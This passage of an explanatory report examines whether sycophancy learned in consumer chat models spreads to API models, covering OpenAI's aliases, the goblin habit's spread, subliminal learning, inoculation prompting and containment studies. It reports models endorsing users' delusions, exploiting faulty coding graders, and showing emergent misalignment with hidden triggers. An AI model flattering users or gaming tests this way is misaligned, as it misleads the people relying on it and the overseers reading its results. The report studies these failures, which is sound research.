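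Even so, the fixed models have lasted much longer. By its shutdown date, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 will have been available for almost 26 months. OpenAI withdrew gpt-5.3-chat-latest after a little over five months, and changed the model behind it during that time. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for the GPT-4o snapshots, so when they shut down, the vendor will have to rerun its 200 contracts on a model that reflects two more years of OpenAI's training decisions.

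### Which API models received the April 2025 update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to release on 24 April 2025, is a natural test of how far a change to ChatGPT spreads. In the few days before the rollback, developers could call GPT-4o through a dated snapshot, the plain name gpt-4o, or chatgpt-4o-latest, and they could also use GPT-4.1.

The dated snapshots almost certainly did not receive the update, since the August and November 2024 versions both predate it. GPT-4.1 was a separate model that OpenAI had released ten days before the update. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias, so OpenAI could have pointed it to the updated model. However, a developer's list in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, shows the alias pointing to the August 2024 snapshot. API customers could have received the update through the alias only if OpenAI had switched it to the April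 model and then back again, and OpenAI's changelog records no such changes.

The alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed by definition to ChatGPT's current GPT-4o, so it should have received the update. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April, the day after the rollout finished, that the alias "continues to point to the most recent ChatGPT model", and described GPT-4.1 as the steadier choice. This is the closest thing to direct evidence, but the article includes no API output, and the sentence may only repeat OpenAI's documentation of the name.

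OpenAI's own accounts do not settle whether the April update to GPT-4o reached the API. Its post-mortem discusses GPT-4o in ChatGPT and never mentions the API. The release note for the March update named chatgpt-4o-latest, but the notes for the April update and its reversal did not, which may mean that the April version stayed in ChatGPT. The lack of an entry for the April update in the developer changelog does not support this reading, because the March update has no entry either and it did reach the API.

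Most likely, chatgpt-4o-latest served the sycophantic model for a few days and the other GPT-4o names did not. If so, the division protected developers who had pinned a snapshot but not those who had chosen ChatGPT's model. A company that used only the API could then have received the worst known result of ChatGPT's approval training.

### How the variants converged on one model

By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was retiring most of the specialised names. Its *Deprecations* lists nine chat and Codex variants that the company shut down in July and August. For eight of them, including all four chat models, it recommended the general model gpt-5.6-sol as the replacement. For the ninth, gpt-5.1-codex-mini, it recommended a smaller general model, gpt-5.6-terra. Nine months earlier, when OpenAI announced the end of chatgpt-4o-latest, it had directed developers to another chat variant, gpt-5.1-chat-latest.

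OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and the API on the same day, 9 July. Developers who followed OpenAI's advice would therefore switch from a model tuned for conversation to one that paying ChatGPT users were also using, at least until OpenAI released a version of it for everyday chat in August.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models also serve both chat and API users. When GPT-6 Astra launched, 9to5Mac reported that OpenAI planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and through the API. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the API under the same model name, gpt-6.1-sol (OpenAI, 2026).

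Convergence on one general model has opposite effects on two groups of customers. Developers who had built on a chat alias move to a model that OpenAI did not tune specifically for chat, which should help them. Developers of coding tools have lost a line of models that consumers never used and now rely on the general one. Any disposition in gpt-5.6-sol, good or bad, reaches both groups. One model is easier to test than nine, so a fault may be easier to find, but it will affect more customers.

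OpenAI did keep one alias for chat, chat-latest, but changed its definition. In May and June 2026 the changelog defined it as the newest Instant model in ChatGPT. From August it was the newest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers, and in October OpenAI added Business and Enterprise subscribers. The wording no longer mentioned Instant models, so a developer who chose the alias in May for a fast model that answered without reasoning could not assume it would keep pointing to one.

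OpenAI last repointed the chat-latest alias on 24 November, the day after it released the chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol. If the October definition still holds, the alias now points to that version, but neither the August nor the October entry names the model behind it.

The model in ChatGPT very probably has different weights from the GPT-6.2 Sol that OpenAI sells to developers. The changelog entries for chat-latest refer to an "underlying model snapshot" that OpenAI regularly updates. A new system prompt alone could make ChatGPT more conversational, but it would not create a new snapshot. OpenAI has not published the training recipe for either version, so it is unknown whether they differ by a short final round of training on tone or by much more.

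### How other developers divide their models

Anthropic separates its chat and API products through the system prompt. It publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps and notes that they do not apply to the API. Through 2025, it sold models under the same names in the apps and the API and had no counterpart to chat-latest. A law firm that switched from the app to the API would lose the app's instructions but, as far as Anthropic's documentation indicates, keep the same weights. Its protection from engagement tuning would therefore depend on how Anthropic had trained and selected that model.

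In 2025 Google also used the name Gemini 2.5 Pro in both the Gemini app and its API. The API had stable model names as well as "latest" aliases that Google could switch to a different model. The shared names suggest that Google and Anthropic divided their models less than OpenAI did, but they don't prove that every user of a named model got identical weights, since OpenAI used "GPT‑5.6 Sol" for two versions at once.

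xAI made a clearer split with Grok 4.1. It released the model to users of its consumer apps and the social network X on 17 November 2025, after a quiet trial in which people preferred the new model's answers to the old one's about 65% of the time. xAI promoted its personality and emotional intelligence. Two days later developers got Grok 4.1 Fast, a model that xAI had trained for using tools and offered in reasoning and non-reasoning versions. The shared version number does not reveal how much of the consumer model's training went into the API one. A customer who read about Grok 4.1's charm and then called Grok 4.1 Fast was in any case buying something else.

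Meta provided the most public example of two variants behaving differently. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the voting site LMArena, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had optimised for conversation and whose weights it had not released. That version's answers tended to be long, enthusiastic and full of emoji. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the version was customised for human preference. They also added the version that developers could download, which ranked 32nd.

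LMArena's votes are an approval signal, so the 30-place gap between the two versions of Maverick gives some idea of how much a developer can gain by tuning for approval. It does not measure how the two versions would review a contract, and the released version may also have been tuned for approval, but less heavily or in a different way. The episode is mildly encouraging for separating chat and API models, because Meta evidently could tune one variant to please voters and give businesses different weights to download. However, the businesses that chose Maverick for its ranking had relied on votes for a model they couldn't get.

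## How a trait rewarded in one product reaches another

Two variants with different weights can still share a trait if their training is linked, which can happen in four ways. Both variants may be built from a model that already had the trait. The developer may also score both with the same reward model or grader, train the professional model on conversations from the consumer product, or train one model on the other's answers.

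OpenAI has described some version of all four. It has rarely said whether evidence of what users like came along.

### The four routes

Variants built from the same model inherit whatever it learned before they split, as the chat version that OpenAI built on GPT-6.2 Sol did. Variants that split right after pre-training share a model that no one has yet rewarded for pleasing people, while those that split near the end of post-training share nearly everything. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for Sol, so it is an inference from the company's practice with GPT-4o that Sol had some approval training before the split.

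A reward model is easy to share because it can score text from any model, as Meta's heart predictor did with ten versions of its chat model. A developer could train a similar predictor on consumers' thumbs-up clicks, then use it as one of several signals in training a model for software companies. The business model's training set would contain no consumer conversations, and the model need not share any weights with the consumer chat model. The purchasing manager's contract reviewer, built on the business model, would still have learned to write what chat users like. OpenAI has described sharing only a grader with the opposite aim, the sycophancy score it used in training the GPT-5 models. It has not said whether it also shared approval-based rewards between chat and API models.

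Consumer conversations are the best documented route, since OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their terms that they may train on these conversations. Neither company limits the resulting models to consumer products. Whether a given API model learned from people's reactions or only from their questions has to be inferred.

A model trained on another model's answers copies their manner as well as their facts, so it can pick up a trait rewarded in the other product without using any click data. OpenAI has confirmed that it reuses model outputs in fine-tuning, but has not confirmed that it has trained an API variant on a chat variant's answers.

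### Whose conversations developers may train on

By default, OpenAI may train on conversations in personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains that users can opt out and that temporary chats are not used for training. OpenAI trains on content from business accounts and the API only if the organisation opts in. The *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* applies the same opt-in default to OpenAI's education and healthcare workspaces.

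Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they opted in. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that the company changed this in August 2025, so users now have to opt out. Its business terms are stricter but contain an exception for feedback.

| Account | Default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | OpenAI may train on conversations | The user opts out or uses a temporary chat |
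| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare; OpenAI's API | OpenAI does not train on content | The organisation opts in |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code on those accounts | Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions | The user opts out, but Anthropic may still use feedback and chats flagged for safety review |
| Claude for Work; Anthropic's API | Anthropic does not train on chats or coding sessions | The customer joins a partner programme, submits feedback or otherwise opts in |

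These terms limit whose data a developer may train on, but not which of its models it may train with that data. OpenAI writes that shared content improves "our models" and their general capabilities, which could include the models it sells to businesses. An Enterprise subscription keeps the manager's contract out of the training data, but the model used to review the contract could still be trained on other people's chats. A promise not to train on a customer's data therefore addresses confidentiality but doesn't rule out flattery learned from other users.

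The defaults may even skew the training data towards consumers. A lawyer's irritation at a flattering contract review is less likely to end up in OpenAI's training data than a student's pleasure at a flattering essay review, because the lawyer's firm probably has a business account. Developers can correct for this by hiring professional raters or working with business testers, as OpenAI did with coding startups for GPT-5.

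The exception for feedback means that approval signals can also come from professional work. In *How do you use personal data in model training?*, which covers commercial accounts, Anthropic states that it may train on material that customers report through the thumbs buttons. A manager who presses thumbs-up on a pleasing review could give Anthropic both the exchange and the approval. Its page for consumer accounts, *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, has a similar provision. Anthropic does not explain on either page whether a thumbs-up becomes a reward, helps its staff find faults, or serves some other purpose. Whatever Claude learns from consumers can easily reach API customers, since Anthropic has sold models under the same names in its apps and its API.

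### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a detailed account of how a habit of mentioning goblins spread from a consumer feature to a professional product. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for specific verbal habits, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the words a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

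Mentions of creatures increased again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. The Nerdy system prompt called for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension "through playful use of language". The parts of the prompt that OpenAI has published don't mention creatures.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. To see what that means, take 100,000 responses containing 300 mentions (an invented total). The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 200 of them, or 8 per hundred responses. The other 97,500 would contain 100, or about 1 per thousand. The rate under Nerdy was therefore about 78 times the rate elsewhere:

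(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Yet a third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality. Mentions were 78 times rarer in those conversations, but they still added up because nearly all conversations took place without that personality. Some of that third was not leakage, since some people ask ChatGPT about goblins.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding product, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage measures how often the signal scored them higher, not by how much, but reinforcement learning can turn even a small preference into a habit if it is consistent.

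OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why the habit appeared without the prompt, it tracked how often the model mentioned goblins with and without the prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 4% to 8%, a rate of 0.05% without it would have risen to about 0.1%. If the model had learned to mention goblins only when asked to be nerdy, only the first rate would have risen.

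Reused outputs made things worse. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained creatures, so the model produced more creatures in training. OpenAI then used model-generated outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model still more comfortable with the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

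OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Although OpenAI never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5, the model used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed them immediately.

OpenAI suppressed the habit in Codex with an instruction. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and barred GPT-5.5 from talking about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without the instruction. A developer who called GPT-5.5 through the API with other instructions would presumably have seen the same habit, although OpenAI gives no figures for the API.

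### How far the goblin case extends to flattery

The Nerdy reward was for style. OpenAI does not connect it to thumbs-up clicks, return visits or any other measure of approval or usage, so the goblins are not an example of engagement tuning. They are useful for tracing how a rewarded trait spreads from one product to another, because the word is easy to count and nobody at OpenAI meant to put it in a coding tool.

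The case also doesn't include two separately trained variants of the same generation. The habit spread from one prompt to others within a model, and then from one generation of models to the next. By the time it reached Codex, OpenAI had merged its coding models with the main line. A separate coding model might not have picked up the habit, but it would have needed separate fine-tuning data as well as separate weights, because many of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples already contained the creatures.

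OpenAI's explanation of the spread is convincing, but the company does not report testing it by training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the mentions of goblins disappeared. It is also unclear how GPT-5.5 picked up the habit. The reused answers are one source, but GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI removed the reward, so the reward may also have affected it directly.

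Sycophancy might spread more or less easily than goblins did. Before the investigation, OpenAI had no test that penalised goblins, but it did train GPT-5 against sycophancy, which could offset some of the sycophancy that spreads from another product. Flattery is far harder to filter, though, because an engineer can search a dataset for "goblin" and delete the results, but no search term finds answers that agreed with a mistaken user. Even with a searchable word, OpenAI took about four months to find the Nerdy connection after first counting mentions of the creatures.

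The case therefore shows that OpenAI's training could carry a trait from a consumer personality into a programming tool without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how much approval-driven flattery spreads in the same way.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

OpenAI's filter was based on the assumption that a habit spreads through text that displays it, but experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that this is not always true. Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests its limits.

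One model, the teacher, receives a system prompt that gives it a trait, such as an obsession with cats. It then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. The student is never given the prompt about cats, but it sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

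Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they found it for some animals. If the same thing happened with flattery, a developer could remove every flattering sentence from a chat variant's outputs, train an API variant on the rest, and still pass on some of the tendency to flatter.

The student and teacher usually have to be closely related models for a trait to transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model, though other researchers have achieved transfer between different models by using a broad range of queries. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups the known methods as "covert influence", in which a human reader or an AI judge finds little or no trace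 of the trait in the training data. Chat and API variants derived from the same model are the sort of pair in which one would expect this transfer.

Other results suggest the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their student models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. The *rank* sets how much the add-on can learn. Transfer was strongest at middle ranks and weak or absent at very low and very high ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

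The transfer also depended on the system prompt. At the best rank for a fondness for wolves, a Qwen student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% after, when training and testing used the same system prompt. The figure fell to 12.9% when the test had no system prompt, and to 19.9% when the prompt told the model that it was ChatGPT.

*Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex bias, the claim that AI is superior to humans. A habit of agreeing with people is arguably more complex than having a favourite animal, so it may also be less likely to transfer. However, OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results.

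If a developer trains all of a model's weights, hidden transfer of this kind is probably a minor risk. Ordinary imitation is a larger one, because a model trained on a chat variant's flattering answers can learn flattery from the text itself.

### Inoculation prompting

A developer might want to confine a trait to one setting, so that the same weights could serve as a warm companion in the chat product and a blunt reviewer elsewhere. Or it might want a model to learn what is useful from its consumer data without learning the flattery. Two research teams published a technique for this second goal in October 2025 and called it *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and removes the instruction afterwards, and much of the behaviour disappears.

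Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English but still often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already prompts the model to answer in Spanish, so there is less pressure during training to change how it behaves without the instruction.

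They applied the same idea to *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated the general misbehaviour. The instruction had to describe the problem, since a placebo that closely resembled a working instruction but left out the part about faulty code did not help.

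This may explain why mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. The prompt's instruction to be playful accounted for playful answers but, as far as OpenAI has shown, not for mentions of creatures. OpenAI has not tested this explanation.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on sycophancy. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model praised the user before working through the solution. Because the user was always right in training, the model learned to confirm users' answers even when they were wrong. Most instructions stating that the user was correct, or telling the model to act as if the user were, reduced this tendency, though they usually lowered accuracy slightly on the original kind of problem.

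The wording mattered a great deal. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user mostly left the sycophancy unchanged or increased it, though some did reduce the praise. A contract reviewer treated this way might stop complimenting the manager but still agree that the clause is solid.

Wichers and colleagues found that the instructions that most strongly bring out a behaviour before training tend to suppress it best afterwards. For sycophancy, the correlation was a moderate 0.57. Developers can therefore screen candidate instructions before training, but some models refuse to misbehave on request. That may be why instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026).

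A developer might apply the technique to consumer feedback by training on popular answers with an added line such as "this user wants reassurance", then dropping the line for professional use. Neither team tried this, and both tested only supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI used its thumbs-up signal in reinforcement learning.

### When a trait stays put and when it leaks

A model can pass an ordinary test after inoculation because the bad behaviour has gone or because the test didn't trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked general questions unrelated to programming. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers formatted as a Python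 string, which resembled the code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture.

Further training on harmless chat helped more. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 ordinary examples, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the coding prompt present. That is low, but still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

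Inoculated models had hidden triggers too. After GPT-4.1 had trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought the misalignment back. This effect was weaker when the model trained on answers it had written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers gave misaligned answers only under the exact inoculation instruction, at a rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers.

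These experiments concern much worse behaviour than flattery, but their lesson for testing applies to flattery too. Suppose a developer inoculates a model against consumers' taste for reassurance, and the model does well on neutral prompts. If a vendor then writes "be friendly and encouraging" into a contract tool's instructions, the old behaviour may return. The vendor should therefore test the model with those instructions in place.

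The goblins prompted the most direct study of containment, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to show one of four behaviours: mentioning goblins, agreeing with wrong answers, exploiting flaws in coding tests, or reasoning briefly. They taught each behaviour to each model under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models, and then tested each one under the other prompts as well.

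They measured containment as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under the other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far the training prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The smaller this distance, the more widely the behaviour spread after fine-tuning. The average correlation between distance and containment was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

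"You are a helpful assistant" is close to the default, and goblins learned under it went nearly everywhere. Zhao and colleagues could stop most of this by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = task loss under the training prompt + change in the model's answers under the default prompt

To reduce this total, the model must learn the new behaviour and still answer as before when there is no system prompt. The penalty also preserved the model's earlier behaviour on prompts that the penalty did not include.

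| Behaviour and model | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins, Qwen | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Goblins, Llama | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Exploiting tests, Qwen | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Exploiting tests, Llama | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

Earlier training can weaken the containment, even when it teaches an unrelated trait. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins when it had no system prompt, and then taught it sycophancy under other prompts, the containment of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Commercial post-training has many stages, so a developer who has checked that a trait stays contained after one sequence of training can't assume it will after another.

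They also tested reinforcement learning on coding problems with a faulty grader that let a model pass without solving the task. After ordinary training, Qwen exploited the fault in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. A version of the penalty cut this to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested and kept most of the improvement in accuracy. With inoculation prompting, the rates were still between 23% and 45%.

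That last result leaves open whether inoculation works in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models, where it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. Anthropic was trying to stop cheating from spreading into general misbehaviour, while Zhao and colleagues measured the cheating itself, in a far smaller model. They also treat a context as a fixed system prompt, so it is unclear what happens when the context comes from the conversation, as when a manager pastes in a contract and mentions that it looks fine.

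If the pattern holds in larger models, the effects of approval training should be harder to contain than the goblins were. Nerdy was an unusual personality that produced only one response in forty, yet its habit still spread beyond it. Thumbs-up clicks come largely from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the model behaves much as it does by default, and Zhao and colleagues found that the effects of training spread furthest when it is close to the default. The penalty they tested would not help, because it preserves the default behaviour, which a company tuning its main chat product wants to change. A developer could instead hold the model's answers under professional prompts fixed while tuning the default. This is mathematically possible, but Zhao and colleagues tested only preserving the default.

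## What side-by-side tests of chat and API models show

If the effects of approval training in ChatGPT have spread to the models that OpenAI sells to developers, the purchasing manager should get similar flattery from ChatGPT and those models. The transfer experiments cannot show whether this has happened, because they used models trained specifically for that research. A more direct check is to ask a commercial chat model and its API counterpart the same questions and compare the answers.

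### A fair test

An ideal test would give identical prompts to the chat and API variants of the same model generation. Some prompts would come from professional work and some from personal conversations, since a model could be blunt about a contract but indulgent about a break-up. Neither variant would have a system prompt, and both would do about the same amount of reasoning before answering. The tester would repeat every prompt many times because answers vary between runs.

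A reviewer that overlooks the liability cap may be flattering the manager, or it may just be bad at contracts. To tell these apart, the tester could submit every contract twice, once without comment and once with the remark that the clause looks solid:

sycophancy = share of flaws missed after the remark − share missed without it

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chat variant misses 10% of flaws without the remark and 25% after it, while the API variant misses 4% and 17%. The API variant is the better reviewer in both cases, but the remark raises its miss rate by 13 points and the chat variant's by 15, so the two are almost equally sycophantic.

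Side-by-side tests need to control for reasoning and system prompts because either can create a difference unrelated to engagement tuning. A model that reasons before answering has more chance to notice that the user is wrong, and a system prompt can contain an instruction to be warm or to avoid warmth. Differences in reasoning were hard to avoid when GPT-5 launched, because ChatGPT's fast model answered immediately while the API's main model reasoned first.

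Even this test would not show whether any sycophancy came from ChatGPT's users or from other people who rated the answers.

### OpenAI's scores for GPT-5

The most direct comparison is in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. OpenAI gave three models a fixed set of messages that resembled ChatGPT traffic and could draw out a bad response, then scored the replies for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main (ChatGPT's fast model) scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning model that developers received) scored 0.040.

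The API variant did slightly better than the chat variant, by 0.012. The fall from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main was 0.093, about eight times as large. On this measure, a vendor still using GPT-4o would have gained far more by moving to either GPT-5 model than by choosing the better of the two.

The gap between the variants may not even be real. OpenAI does not give confidence intervals or the number of messages. If each score were simply the share of answers that were sycophantic, and each model gave n independent answers, the standard error of the difference between two scores p₁ and p₂ would be:

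√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

By the usual 95% standard, OpenAI would need about 2,300 answers from each model to distinguish the two variants (0.052 and 0.040), but only about 77 to distinguish the two generations (0.145 and 0.052). The improvement between generations is therefore much better supported than the difference between variants.

Reasoning also makes the gap harder to interpret. It might account for the whole 0.012, or the developer model might be more prone to flattery, with reasoning removing some of it before the answer. OpenAI could have made the test fairer by also scoring the API's minimal-reasoning option.

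Other results in the same card show that the two variants were far from interchangeable. The table includes jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help, and HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations.

| Test | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main (chat) | o3 | gpt-5-thinking (API) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 | Not given | 0.040 |
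| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 6.3% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe answers to jailbreaks about violence | 4.5% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Hallucination rate on short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52% | 47% | 46% | 40% |
| HealthBench Hard (higher is better) | 0.0% | 25.5% | 31.6% | 46.2% |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-main, the chat model, as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. Each model is closer to its predecessor than to the other GPT-5 model in its resistance to jailbreaks. But the chat model is less sycophantic than GPT-4o and close to gpt-5-thinking on that measure. Something in GPT-5's training evidently made the chat model less sycophantic without changing its resistance to jailbreaks.

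The missing figure for o3 matters because, if o3 already scored about 0.04, the reasoning line did not improve and the large fall between generations happened only in the chat line.

In early A/B tests on real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI also found that sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. This is broadly consistent with the 64% fall on the fixed messages. But both are chat models, and OpenAI published no such figure for gpt-5-thinking. It also left out the starting rate, so these percentages don't show how common sycophancy remained.

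None of these scores comes from a test specifically of professional work. The fixed messages imitated ChatGPT traffic, and an OpenAI analysis from September 2025 found that 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. OpenAI picked messages likely to cause trouble, so its test set may have had a different share of work messages. A buyer therefore can't assume that a score of 0.040 applies to work on contracts.

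### A correction that both variants received

OpenAI also used sycophancy scores of this kind as a reward signal when it trained the GPT-5 models. It says it trained "our models" this way, without limiting the claim to the chat variant. So it apparently also trained the developer model against the sycophancy that had become notorious in ChatGPT.

This makes the similar scores hard to interpret. In one hypothetical case, the chat variant would have scored 0.20 before the correction and the API variant 0.06, because only the chat variant had approval training. In another, both would have scored 0.20 because both had it. A strong enough correction could bring both variants to around 0.05 in either case. OpenAI could find out which case is closer to the truth by testing copies of the models saved before the correction, but it has not published such a test.

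The scores may also make the models look slightly less sycophantic than they are. If OpenAI used the same kind of grader in training and testing, the models could have learned to avoid only the obvious flattery it recognised, as the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler warned can happen. The online figures are somewhat reassuring because they come from ordinary conversations, but OpenAI does not explain how it identified sycophancy there either.

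Complete separation between chat and API models would have a drawback, because the links that let goblins into a coding tool can also spread fixes. The complaints about GPT-4o came largely from ChatGPT users, and a developer model with an entirely independent training process would have benefited only if OpenAI had repeated the repair work on it.

### GPT-4.1 and o3 in the Anthropic–OpenAI exchange

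In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. The models Anthropic tested included GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had built for developers. If separate development protected a model from sycophancy, GPT-4.1 should have shown little of it.

GPT-4.1 did badly in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which tested it alongside GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude Opus 4 invented scenarios, wrote system prompts and played the users. Most conversations ran for 32 turns, and some ran for 80. Claude Opus 4 also scored the transcripts, without being told which model had produced them.

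Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. The most serious kind of sycophancy, endorsing a user's apparent delusions, occurred at least occasionally in all six models and was especially common in GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. In one conversation, a simulated user who was coming off an antipsychotic drug described a friend who could put out streetlights by walking under them. GPT-4.1 replied that it was "honored to witness this moment of discovery".

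The models usually gave in gradually. They first doubted the belief and suggested that the user seek help, then became encouraging after the user ignored this for a few turns. A test that asks each question only once would miss this. A manager who insists three times that the clause is fine may get a different review from one who mentions it once, though Bowman and colleagues did not test contracts.

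The GPT-4.1 result is good evidence that building a model for developers does not by itself prevent sycophancy, but weak evidence about where the sycophancy came from. Claude Opus 4 had the same problem, and Anthropic sold it under one name in its apps and its API. A model can therefore become sycophantic without copying a separate, more heavily tuned chat version.

The results give mixed support to the idea that reasoning before answering makes a model less sycophantic. The best of the six models, o3, is a reasoning model, but so is o4-mini, which was not an exception. Even o3 failed in one scenario, after the simulated user's side set a system prompt asking it to emphasise empathy. It accepted a cancer patient's claim that an oncologist was poisoning them and gave detailed advice on collecting evidence. A software vendor that asks for a supportive tone could undo some of the benefit of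 choosing a less sycophantic model.

Bowman and colleagues warn that their absolute scores are not meaningful because they depend heavily on the 250 scenario ideas they started from. Clear differences between models are more reliable. The scenarios were extreme, and the system prompts varied between conversations. They also list one model only as "GPT-4o", which in mid-2025 could have meant a dated snapshot or the version then in ChatGPT, so the comparison does not establish that GPT-4.1 was more sycophantic than the model in ChatGPT.

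Anthropic's response to its own results may not have reached developers. Bowman and colleagues mention recent changes to system prompts that should reduce the effects of sycophancy for many users. If these were the prompts for the Claude apps, a developer calling the same model through the API would not have received the improvement.

The exchange ended before GPT-5 was available. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its half of the exchange that GPT-5 showed substantial improvements in sycophancy, so GPT-4.1's failure should not count against later developer models.

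### Spiral-Bench and the changing chat alias

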